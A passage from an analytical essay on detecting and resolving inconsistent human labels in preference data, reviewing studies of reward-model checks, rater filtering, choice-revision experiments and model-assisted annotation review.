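### How many flags would be false?

A false flag points to two judgements that don't contradict each other. Suppose a system finds 1,000 pairs of neighbouring cases. In 800 of them the two cases are equivalent, and raters contradict themselves on 17% of these, which gives 136 real contradictions. In the other 200 the cases differ in substance, and raters rightly judge them differently 60% of the time, which gives 120 false flags. The system flags all 256 pairs that were judged differently, so 47% of its flags are false.

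This happens even though 80% of the pairs were equivalent, because people give different answers much more often when they have a reason to. The figure was similar in PluriHarms, where 44% of the apparent contradictions matched a real difference between the prompts.

A stricter cut-off would make a smaller share of the flags wrong, but the system would miss more real contradictions. If the cut-off kept 400 of the equivalent pairs and 20 of the others, the system would flag 68 real contradictions and 12 false ones. Only 15% of the flags would be wrong, but half of the real contradictions would be missed.

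False flags also go to the wrong raters. If the system mistakes two different cases for equivalent ones, it flags a rater who notices the difference and answers them differently, but never one who skims both and gives the same answer.

A developer can estimate the share of false flags by checking a random sample, but someone has to decide which ones are false. *VariErr NLI* (2024), the dataset of sentence judgements that Chew and colleagues analysed, leaves that decision to the person who gave the label, and counts the label as an error only if they later reject every explanation they wrote for it. By that standard, a flag is false if the rater stands by both answers. However, the raters in that study had read their colleagues' explanations by then, which may have influenced them.

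### Can a reward model filter out false flags?

A model could check each flag before a rater sees it. Results on contrast pairs give some idea of how well this might work. Shen and colleagues gave reward models one instruction from a contrast pair, along with both answers, and counted how often the right answer scored higher. Models built on LLaMa-7B were right 53.6% of the time, barely above chance. A majority vote among three of the researchers reached 82.8% on 100 examples.

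A second test kept the answer the same and changed the instruction. The models scored 49.4% and the people 81.7%. This is weaker evidence against the models, because standard training compares only responses to the same request. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one request would leave the training loss unchanged, so scores for different requests have no common scale.

The human figures are surprisingly low for a task that should be trivial in cases like RAM and ROM. In some pairs, either answer would probably be acceptable. For example, one contrast pair is two tweets about the same quarterback being picked first in a draft, and their paraphrases are almost interchangeable.

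Those reward models are old, and a current language model would surely detect that RAM and ROM need different answers, but subtler differences are still difficult. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then write new requests that each suited one of the four. One new request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation aimed at teenagers in a safety workshop.

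Of the 24 reward models Zhou and Li tested, the best chose correctly between two responses 70% of the time. The best score for picking the right response out of four was 49%. The model that was most accurate on pairs gave the same ranking for three wordings of a request only 58% of the time. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four responses at once, was almost as accurate on pairs but gave the same ranking only 16% of the time. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the examples by hand, but they don't report a human score, so some of the models' errors may reflect doubtful examples.

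The next table shows the check's results on the 256 hypothetical flags at different levels of accuracy, assuming it recognises real and false flags equally well. The accuracy levels come from the 2024 reward models, the best 2026 model and the human panel, none of which did exactly this task.

| Accuracy of the check | Real contradictions kept | False flags left | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
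| No check | 136 | 120 | 47% |
| 54% | 73 | 55 | 43% |
| 70% | 95 | 36 | 27% |
| 83% | 113 | 20 | 15% |

A poor check is worse than none, since it throws away nearly half of the real contradictions and hardly improves the rest.

### Predicting a rater from their past labels

A rater's earlier labels can suggest how they would judge a new case, even if they have never seen anything very similar. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ARTICLE* on ratings of offensive comments. They gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, ten of a rater's labels and asked it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed offensive comments and false alarms. If the score for a rater fell below a cut-off, the researchers treated that rater as inconsistent and removed all of their labels.

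One dataset contained 20,000 comments from social media and discussion sites, and the other contained 2,338 YouTube comments about US cable news. At a cut-off of 0.45, about 70% of raters remained in the first dataset and 55% in the second. More than 80% of the comments remained in each.

Dutta and colleagues then used the same model to predict the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents. It nearly always did better after the removals, and it also did better than after filtering with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others. For Democrats, F1 was 0.70 against 0.67 in the first dataset and 0.62 against 0.45 in the second.

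This test is partly circular because the researchers recalculated each group's labels after removing the raters whom the model predicted badly. The remaining labels were bound to be easier for the model to predict, even if they were no more accurate.

The scores for individual raters may also be very noisy. In the first dataset, raters worked through sets of 20 comments, so someone who did one set had only ten labels left for the test. Suppose the rater and the model both label two comments offensive, and each labels two more offensive that the other doesn't. F1 is 0.50, which is above the cut-off. If the rater had answered differently on one of the two shared comments, F1 would be 0.29, and all of the rater's labels would be removed.

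The results don't depend entirely on the choice of language model. When each model marked the half of the raters whose ratings it predicted worst, any two models had about 75% to 81% of their marked raters in common, compared with 50% by chance. However, the models may also tend to label the same things offensive.

Those views matter because ten examples leave a lot to guess. One supposedly inconsistent rater was offended by a comment that called rioting over abortion "just ridiculous", but not by one that called abortion opponents "fringe crazies". Dutta and colleagues see a contradiction because both comments say the government shouldn't control abortion. But a rater who sympathised with the protesters could consistently object to the first comment and accept the second. Other ratings are harder to defend, such as marking "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive. The researchers acknowledge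 that their method can't reliably distinguish justified differences from real inconsistencies. It can also miss careless raters, since someone who calls every comment offensive is easy to predict.

For preference data, a system could flag individual labels that differ from a confident prediction, which would be less drastic than removing raters entirely. The developer should then repeat each prediction using ten labels from a different rater. If the prediction stays the same, it probably reflects the model's general tendencies and provides little evidence about the original rater's habits.

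Another option is to train a model to predict whether a label is wrong, without predicting the label itself. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), based on a large company programme for labelling search data, suggests that such models may transfer better between tasks because many tasks share some signs of error. But the model has to learn from labels that someone has already checked, so its predictions reflect the checker's opinion.

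### Disagreement with a committee of reward models

Comparing each label with a reward model's prediction is the easiest method, because it needs no repeated items and no record of who gave which label. It is also the least direct test of self-contradiction. A rater who always prefers short answers could be consistent and still get a flag whenever the model scores a longer one higher.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the HH-RLHF labels with the preferences of eight highly rated reward models. All eight disagreed with the label on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 18.7%. In one pair where all eight disagreed, someone asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred the advice to ask the dog over a suggestion of a bed and toys.

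To find out why labels and models disagreed, the researchers sampled 40 pairs at each of four levels of agreement and had three people judge them again. Where all eight models had rejected the label and the new majority also opposed it, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to clear mislabelling. The rest involved matters of taste, or pairs in which both responses were harmful or wrong. The published percentages are consistent with 33 such cases, 21 of them mislabelled, which would mean that only about half of the 40 labels all eight models rejected were clear mistakes.

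So on roughly seven of the 40 pairs, no human majority opposed the original label. If each model were wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors were independent, all eight would reject a correct label only about three times in a million. Their errors must overlap a good deal, perhaps because the models learned from similar data, so unanimity is weaker evidence against a label than it looks.

It isn't clear how many models should have to disagree with a label before the system flags it. In the benchmark by Yeh and Li, the best method was to remove labels that most of a six-model committee rejected. Removing only the labels that all six rejected lowered the trained model's average score on three of the four datasets, in one case from 6.3 to 3.3. This is odd, because the best method removes those labels too. Differences between training runs may explain part of it.

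The split votes are useful too. Yeh and Li found that their committee and a single language-model judge disagreed mostly on pairs of similar quality, where the single judge still had to choose one response. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck labels that every reward model rejects, and assigning extra raters to pairs on which the models split. They didn't test the recheck. Their cleaning method instead reverses the unanimously rejected labels, which would also reverse some labels that reflected a rater's taste.

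A more cautious system would use the committee only to choose among conflicts it had already found in the rater's own answers. Even then, the choice could push the labels toward the model's, even if the rater never saw them. Suppose a rater tosses a coin on a set of close calls, so that half the labels match the model's. If the system sends back only the labels that don't match and the rater tosses again, 75% will match. Sending back equal numbers of matching and non-matching labels would keep the share at 50% but double the number of rechecks.

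## What do people do when shown their own contradictions?

The simplest flag shows a rater two of their own conflicting answers, without judging the responses, and lets them change either, both or neither. Economists have tested this most carefully, using choices between lotteries. In their laboratory experiments, people changed an answer to remove the conflict about half the time. They did so less often when they worked online or had a reason to answer differently. The changes made people more consistent, but there is only weak evidence that they improved the answers.

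### Lottery choices that break a person's own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked whether people who break the standard rules of rational choice see this as a mistake. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw six rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Each decision could affect their pay, because everyone received the outcome of one decision drawn at random. Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, as a check on how many people would accept any rule at all.

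Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many based on questions that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. In the last stage, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Accepted it | Broke it at least once, of those who accepted | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
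|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice whenever the same pair appears (consistency) | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C (transitivity) | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B (irrelevant alternatives) | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't change your choice when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one (independence) | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
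| Don't change your choice when a part that both lotteries share is replaced (branch independence) | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chances of high prizes (dominance) | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The last three columns are shares of conflicts. Over all 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time and made some other change 3% of the time. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

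The consistency rule is the closest match to a rater judging the same item twice. The appendix to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports that participants saw two pairs of lotteries twice each, not back to back. The researchers picked pairs that people find hard to choose between. Participants who had accepted the rule contradicted themselves on about 28% of these repeats. They then made their answers match in 41 of the 52 conflicts, and nobody dropped the rule. People evidently agree that identical questions should get identical answers, even on close calls. The published counts don't show whether participants kept their first answer or their second.

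The results were very different when people had a reason to answer differently. In one test of independence, people chose between a certain $10 and an 80% chance of $13.50, and then between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second pair cuts every chance of winning in the first to a quarter, so the rule requires the same choice in both. But the $10 is certain only in the first pair, which makes it more appealing there. Of the 37 people who had accepted the rule and broke it here, only 11 changed their choices to fit it, while 21 left the conflict unresolved.

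Participants may also have grown tired of revising. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, people accepted more rules and faced more conflicts, and the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. A rater who receives many flags may well start dismissing them.

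### Two answers side by side

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same options in several ways. One screen might show a gamble in two steps and another only its overall odds. The software later showed participants pairs of their own answers and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. It never asked them to accept a rule. About half of the pairs already matched, so being asked the question did not always mean that a participant's answers were contradictory.

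The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They made conflicting answers match 46.0% of the time, but changed matching answers only 1.9% of the time. People therefore don't change their answers just because someone asks about them. However, the students may have changed conflicting answers to look consistent, which would also explain why they left matching answers alone.

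Participants also chose reasons from a list. Combining those reasons with the revision rate gives a rough breakdown of 100 contradictions:

- In 21, the participant changed an answer and called the original a mistake.
- In 18, the participant changed an answer because the questions had changed what they wanted.
- In 31, the participant kept both answers because the situations were different enough.
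- In 18, the participant found some options equally good, whether or not they changed an answer.

The remaining 12 or so cover confusion, uncertainty and other reasons. Wu's experiment with swapped chat responses gives reason not to take such explanations too literally. If they are taken at face value, only about a fifth of the flags corrected a mistake. Nearly as many changed the participant's preference, as one would expect if people construct preferences when asked. A label revised because the preference changed may describe what the rater wants after several rounds of questions more accurately than what they would have preferred without those questions.

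Participants' overall contradiction rate fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second, but for one rule it barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.2%. Under that rule, having turned down a safe investment earlier should not affect a later choice. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably care about the regret they would feel. If participants had only wanted to look consistent, they should have removed these contradictions too.

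### When people stand by both answers

Slovic and Tversky (1974) found much more resistance in an earlier experiment. As Benjamin and colleagues describe it, participants made choices that tested the independence rule, read an argument for choosing the other way, and then chose again. Most broke the rule the first time, and few changed their answers. The study had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse confirmed the result in two much larger studies in 2024 and 2025.

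These studies conflict with Nielsen and Rehbeck's less than it seems. They concern the independence rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts with that rule. Participants in these studies also read an argument against the choice they had just made, rather than seeing a neutral flag. In Slovic and Tversky's experiment, people who had followed the rule read a case for breaking it, so the arguments could create contradictions as well as remove them.

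Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. The opposite rules serve as a baseline because a few participants had accepted them and then broken them. These participants changed their choices to fit an opposite rule in 20% of conflicts, even though such rules make little sense. Bayle and colleagues found that people revised significantly more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

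They therefore find no evidence that people see breaches of the other four rules as mistakes. The test is weak for the consistency rule, because so few people accepted its opposite that there were only seven conflicts to compare with. Seven is too few to cast much doubt on the 79% of conflicts in which people made their answers match.

The evidence from online participants, who may be more like remote raters, is less encouraging. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule with 500 people online. Participants revised their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with it, but they also revised them to fit the opposite rule in 31% of conflicts with that one. Revisions like these aren't evidence that people recognised a mistake.

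Participants with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule (36% versus 17%), while above-average scorers did each about equally often. People who changed their choices also clicked sooner than those who dropped the rule (28 seconds versus 41). Some may have complied without much thought, although Nielsen and Rehbeck note that quick responses can also indicate a strong preference.

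Bayle and colleagues then ran their own online experiment on irrelevant alternatives, with 451 people. Of these, 78% accepted the rule but 51% accepted its opposite, so many probably hadn't understood the task. On average, people who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically clear, but in the original laboratory data people corrected 71% of their violations of the real rule.

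### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to make it easier to reject a rule. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look better, and called each rule a "choice assistant". Their layout drew attention to possible regret by showing when one lottery would pay nothing while the other paid €30. At the end, participants reviewed all their choices under a rule at once, including those that had followed it.

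Herweg and colleagues' main analysis covers 237 people, mostly students, and four rules. They counted a violation as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. By comparison, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dropped the rule in only about 22% of the conflicts they resolved.

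The layout of the lotteries doesn't explain this gap. Another 112 participants saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer layout, and the shares of intentional violations were similar for the three rules that people still broke.

Much of the gap comes from whose violations each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had accepted the rule, which excludes those most likely to break it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 75% to 45% for consistency. Based on their figures, the overall share after the restriction would be about 41%, which is much closer to 22% but still above it.

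The 70% figure probably overstates how many people had a considered objection. Among people who broke a rule and then changed nothing in the last stage, those who had declined the rule count as intentional violators, while those who had accepted it count as neither intentional nor mistaken. Doing nothing can therefore raise the intentional total but not the number of mistakes. About 71% of the intentional violations came from people who had declined the rule at the start.

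The results for consistency in the plainer format support this worry. The test consisted of two identical choices, so no difference between the questions could justify different answers. Yet 71% of the clear-cut contradictions counted as intentional. These cases come from at most 30 people, but they seem more likely to reflect indifference, or a wish to keep choosing for oneself, than a principle that requires different answers to the same question.

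Accepting a rule first could also pressure people to comply, since they may feel bound by what they said they wanted. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that it should reduce embarrassment, because participants are in effect advising themselves instead of taking an expert's advice. These experiments can't settle the question, because none of them randomly assigned whether people accepted a rule first. The 30-point drop compares different people and doesn't measure pressure. Benjamin and colleagues got a 46% revision rate without asking anyone to accept a rule, almost the same as Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47%. This suggests that a prior commitment isn't necessary, though the tasks differ a good deal.

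Raters may feel more pressure than these participants did. Nielsen and Rehbeck told people that there were no right or wrong answers, and did not penalize them for leaving a conflict unresolved. A rater usually follows someone else's guideline, for a company that may be tracking their consistency, so the safest response to a flag may be to make the answers match, whatever the rater thinks.

### Does becoming consistent make the answers better?

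Making a rater's contradictory answers match can improve or worsen the data, because the contradiction doesn't show which answer is right. A simple calculation shows that the effect depends heavily on why the answers differed.

Suppose a rater judges each pair of responses twice, then sees only the pairs flagged because their two judgements differed, and must settle on one answer for each. The table gives the chance that the final label favours the better response or, for the close call, the one the rater usually prefers, assuming that repeated judgements are independent.

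| | Clear pair, with 10% slips | Close call, 60–40 preference | Habit that favours the worse response 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no flag | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| After a flag, rater keeps the first answer | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| After a flag, rater judges again in the same way | 97% | 65% | 22% |

In both flagged rows, the two final answers match on every pair, so self-agreement rises to 100%. Keeping the first answer every time only makes the answers look more reliable. A fresh judgement helps a lot with slips on clear pairs, and a more careful one would help even more, up to 99%.

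On close calls, the fresh judgement makes the labels more consistent but also makes the rater's preference look stronger than it is. It raises the share of labels for the preferred response from 60% to 65%, which gives that response a lead of 0.61 points instead of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry model. When a rater's error comes from a bad habit, another judgement makes the labels worse, because it is more likely to repeat the error than to correct it.

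Evidence of real improvement therefore has to come from something other than the answers people have just been asked to reconcile. One way to test for it, used by Benjamin and colleagues, is to compare answers across two sessions. If participants were getting closer to a stable preference, their final answers in the two sessions should match more often than their initial ones, whereas people who were only making their answers consistent might settle on different choices each time.

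Final answers matched across sessions only slightly more often than initial answers, 72.2% of the time compared with 68.1%. If errors are independent and equally common on all choices, the error rate fell from about 20% to 17%. Among participants who saw the same amounts of money both times, matches rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Contradictions within a session fell much more sharply. The median participant went from six to two during the first session. Some of these returned at the start of the second session, but participants still began it with fewer contradictions than they had at the start of the first. Participants seem to have learned something lasting, but much of the added consistency probably did not carry over to the second session.

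Even the small gain may come at least partly from a second look at the questions rather than from seeing contradictions. Every participant went through the flags, so no group simply answered the questions again. Benjamin and colleagues cite several other studies in which people who faced the same problems over several rounds made choices closer to the standard rules. In one, by Breig and Feldman, people became more consistent when they could revise earlier choices, although nobody pointed out any conflicts.

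Revisions also leaned slightly toward riskier investments, even though the software never recommended one. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that most participants had preferred risk all along and made fewer errors when revising. In support, they estimate less random error after revision and no clear change in average attitudes to risk, but they caution that the conclusion depends on their statistical model being right. A developer who saw raters revise flagged labels toward longer responses would likewise be unsure whether they were correcting slips or changing their standards.

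Matching across sessions still tests stability, not correctness. Someone who followed a crude rule, such as always taking the safe option, would pass easily. Benjamin and colleagues looked for four such rules among 109 participants for whom they could tell the rules apart. Only 6% followed one of the rules on every choice, but 19% followed one on at least 60 of 68 choices. To test whether original or revised preference labels better predict raters' later choices, a developer could have raters judge the same pairs again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. A rater who had learned to always pick the longer response would do very well on that test, so the developer would also need pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

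## Does review chosen or advised by a model improve judgements?

Review guided by a model has made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer, such as estimating prices, when the model was right more often than they were. On subjective tasks, model suggestions change people's labels substantially, but it is much harder to tell whether the new labels are better. The evidence is indirect because the models in these experiments flagged judgements that differed from other people's or looked wrong, rather than judgements that contradicted the same rater's other judgements.

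### Five ways to review a price

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, had 643 people in the United States estimate the listing prices of 30 apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Participants saw each apartment's size, number of rooms, monthly fees and a few other details. They had practised on ten other apartments, seeing the real price after each guess. The researchers then randomly assigned them to review their 30 estimates in one of five ways:

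- one at a time, with no help
- one at a time, with a statistical model's price next to each apartment
- in 15 random pairs
- in 15 pairs that a second model chose because the participant had priced the two apartments in the opposite order from most people
- in 15 pairs chosen the same way, with a statement of which apartment most people would consider more expensive

To build the second model, the researchers had 800 other people compare 1,000 pairs of apartments, with 20 people judging each pair. The model predicted the majority's choice 98.4% of the time. Its training data included no real prices, but its ranking matched the order of the real prices on 88.5% of pairs.

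| Type of review | Estimates changed, of those shown | Average gain in accuracy | Moved the model's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% | $8,000 (could be chance) | – |
| Random pairs | 44% | under $1,000 | – |
| Chosen pairs | 69% | $33,000 | 69% of pairs |
| Chosen pairs, majority view stated | 74% | $28,000 | 85% of pairs |
| One at a time, with the model's price | 67% | $105,000 | 65% of estimates |

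People who reviewed random pairs changed nearly half of the estimates they saw and ended up no more accurate, so asking for a review can produce many changes that don't help. In the retirement study by Benjamin and colleagues, students almost never changed answers that already matched, but they were choosing between options rather than estimating prices, which are easy to adjust slightly.

Direct advice produced by far the largest gain. Participants changed about 31% of all their estimates to exactly the model's price, which helped because the model was fairly accurate. The advice also made participants agree with each other more, as would be expected when people copy the same numbers.

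The dollar figures may understate how useful the chosen pairs are for preference labels. An apartment could appear in up to three pairs, so participants reviewed only about 17 of their 30 estimates, and the averages count the rest as no gain. For the apartments they reviewed, the gain was roughly $57,000. Participants also tended to guess low, and comparing two apartments can't reveal that both prices are too low. A preference label records only an order, so it is more relevant whether participants priced the right apartment higher. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that chosen pairs did as well as direct advice on this measure. Both reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order by about five percentage points, from roughly a quarter.

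### How the choice of pairs steers people

Suppose someone has priced a large apartment at $600,000 and a small one at $900,000. When the two appear side by side, the obvious correction is to raise the first price or lower the second, which is also what the model predicts most people would do. Participants who saw chosen pairs without any stated advice moved their prices in the model's direction on 69% of pairs and in the opposite direction on 7%. The researchers suggest that people don't need the advice because they can guess which apartment others would consider more expensive.

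Stating the majority view raised the share of pairs that moved toward the model's judgement from 69% to 85%, but did not increase the gain in accuracy. A pull toward the model could produce this result, but the evidence for one here is weak. The statement led each person to reverse only two or three more of the 435 possible pairs, which would barely change their average accuracy even if every reversal were correct.

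Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recommend having a model choose which pairs people review, without showing them its advice, when it would be wrong to push people toward particular decisions, for instance because that could silence minority opinions. Their own figures are evidence against this recommendation. Participants never saw the model's opinion, but the model selected for review only comparisons where the participant had departed from the majority. The researchers warn that methods for making people agree can steer minorities toward the majority view, and this method seems to be one of them.

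These flags also marked conflicts between the participant and other people, not self-contradictions. Thirty prices always form a single ranking, so they can't contain a cycle, and nobody had priced the same apartment twice before the review. If a developer used the same method on preference labels, a rater who likes short answers might well take the flags as a sign of carelessness and start choosing longer ones.

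### Is the model right more often than the rater?

The apartment models were good at their task, and results were worse with less accurate advice. In a pilot study on predicting criminal risk, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave participants advice that was right only 58% of the time. The advice had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with each other. It brought their answers closer together in some cases and moved them further apart in others, typically when participants had started with the right answer and the advice led them away from it.

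When a rater and a model choose between two options and only one option is right, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The model's accuracy minus the rater's therefore equals the share of all cases in which only the model is right minus the share in which only the rater is right. The model's accuracy matters so much because, if it is lower than the rater's, the rater is right in most of their disagreements.

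People ordered about 75% of the apartment pairs correctly, and the model ordered 88.5% correctly. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in about 72% of disagreements. The real figure was probably higher for the pairs participants saw, because the software prioritized those on which the model was most confident.

Suppose a rater picks the better response 80% of the time and a reward model does so 70% of the time, the best score on pairs in Zhou and Li's test. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 38% of pairs, and the rater is right in 63% of those disagreements. A system that flagged every disagreement would therefore flag about five correct labels for every three wrong ones. This could still help if raters kept their correct labels and changed their wrong ones, but the pilot on criminal risk suggests that people don't reliably do this.

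### Translators reviewing their own marks and a machine's

Professional raters are less easily swayed, at least when the errors are obvious. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) studied translators who regularly evaluate machine translations for Google. They highlight each error and mark it as major or minor, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Three raters marked each document from scratch. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed marks from an automatic system. The researchers didn't tell the raters where any of the marks came from.

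The table gives the results for Chinese to English first and English to German second.

| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks per 100 old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 81%, 83% | 8%, 6% | 11%, 10% | 30, 41 |
| A colleague | 62%, 67% | 13%, 12% | 25%, 21% | 59, 55 |
| An automatic system | 48%, 48% | 23%, 28% | 29%, 25% | 174, 202 |

Raters changed their own marks least and the automatic system's most, as one would hope if they were using their own judgement. Even when reviewing their own work, they added far more marks than they deleted, so the main benefit of a second look was finding errors they had missed. That benefit would carry over only partly to preference labels, because a rater comparing two responses makes only one choice, although they might notice a flaw they had overlooked.

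To test whether reviewers trusted existing marks too much, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document in each language pair. Each false mark labelled a word or two as a major error where none of the three raters had found anything wrong. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few people accepted many of the false marks, including one rater who left 79% unchanged. The researchers had expected a figure close to zero, since marks on random words should be easy to reject. Mistaken flags on preference labels would often be more plausible, so raters would probably accept more of them.

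Review also made separate groups of raters agree more. The researchers compared raters who had reviewed their own marks with raters who had reviewed each other's. Before review, the two groups agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, 53% to 54% of the time for Chinese to English and 57% to 58% for English to German. After both had reviewed, agreement rose to 57% for Chinese to English and 65% to 66% for English to German. Neither group had seen the other's marks, so copying between them can't explain the increase.

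Much of the improvement came without a model. When raters reviewed their own marks, their agreement with colleagues who hadn't reviewed anything rose by about one point in Chinese-to-English translation and three in English-to-German. Reviewing a colleague's marks raised it by about two and four points respectively, but those results combine the work of two people. Agreement is also only a proxy for quality. Raters who mark more text will overlap more by chance, so chance may explain some of the increase in how closely their highlighted passages matched.

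Riley and colleagues also report that starting from an automatic system's marks gave better results than starting from scratch, without taking more human time. They measured quality by agreement with the reviewed human marks, and starting from automatic marks did better in every comparison but one, which was a tie. But the people who reviewed the automatic marks had already marked the same translations from scratch, so reading the text a second time may account for some of the improvement and for the small savings in time (12% and 2%). A fairer test would give the automatic marks to people who had never seen the translations.

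### When the machine marks more errors than people do

In the Google study, the human raters initially found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which the automatic system marked more errors than the humans. In that experiment, 21 professional translators evaluated English-to-German translations, some from scratch and others starting with errors that a GPT-4 system had already marked. The system's designers had tuned it to mark too many errors rather than too few, because they expected deleting a false mark to be quicker than finding a missed error.

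Translators working alone marked 0.45 errors per passage. The system marked 1.51, and translators who started from its marks ended up with 1.63. Those translators also gave lower overall scores, 76.7 out of 100 compared with 81.8 for translators working alone, although the system had suggested no scores. It is hard to say which result is closer to the truth, because the system may have marked real errors that people overlook, or its marks may have made translators stricter about details they would otherwise have accepted.

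The translators still checked the text themselves. Zouhar and colleagues inserted obvious errors that the system had left unmarked, such as "squirrels are never" in place of "again yesterday". Translators with the system's help marked 71% of these errors, and those without it marked 56%. However, translators without help were more likely to score the damaged version lower than the original (86% compared with 76%). Translators also became more sceptical after seeing the system miss an obvious error, accepting 84% of its marks in the document just before one of these tests and 73% in the document just after.

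About 30% of the translators repeated their work two months later, and those with the system's help agreed with themselves more than those without it. The researchers attribute this to everyone starting from the same marks. Because the suggestions were the same both times, a translator who always accepted them would have perfect self-agreement, so higher self-agreement is weak evidence of better judgement here.

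### A warning at the moment of labelling

Suggestions shown before the rater has judged anything can shape the judgement, whereas a flag appears after the rater has chosen an answer. In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of flag in Project Sidewalk, where volunteers look through street photographs and label features that matter to wheelchair users, such as curb ramps and obstacles.

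Their model estimates whether a label is wrong from how the person worked and where they placed the label, without using the photograph. Signs of a mistake include not zooming in, leaving out optional details, and placing a curb ramp label far from any intersection. The model also rates a label as more likely to be correct if other people have put the same kind of label nearby, so it partly measures agreement with others. When it predicts a mistake, the person sees a window with a short tip and a question about whether they are sure. They can then keep the label, remove it or look at examples of common mistakes.

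Thirty-four people labelled the same eight routes, and half of the people received these warnings. The group with warnings placed 1,483 labels, of which 89% were correct, and the other group placed 2,091, of which 64% were correct. The researchers reported an improvement of 19.2% when averaged by person. The group with warnings made fewer mistakes and still placed almost as many correct labels as the other group (1,318 compared with 1,347).

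Most of the gap comes from wrong curb ramp labels. People without warnings placed 487 of them, and people with warnings placed 23. Accuracy for the other label types was 86% with warnings and 78% without. The usual error in Project Sidewalk is to label a driveway as a curb ramp, and one of the tips was not to do that. A participant said that seeing the common mistakes "totally shifted my perspective" on driveways.

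The model gave only 172 warnings, about ten per person, so it can't have caught hundreds of wrong curb ramp labels one by one. More likely, people learned the rule early and stopped making the mistake. With 17 people in each group, the group without warnings may also have happened to include a few who labelled every driveway they saw. Li and colleagues had no group that received the same tips at random moments or all at the start. A clear sentence in the instructions might have achieved much the same improvement.

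Participants rejected 83% of the model's warnings about obstacles and 73% of those about damaged surfaces, two categories in which it was much less accurate. The researchers think that deciding first helped people rely on their own judgement. This is encouraging for flags, but these people could look at the photograph again and see whether something blocked the sidewalk. A rater who rereads two similar chat responses may find nothing that shows which is better. Eight of the 17 people who received warnings said they felt that an AI was watching them, and the researchers suspect that this made them more careful.

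### How easily do people accept a wrong suggestion?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", and the participant judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The main results come from seven tables, four of them with wrong suggestions.

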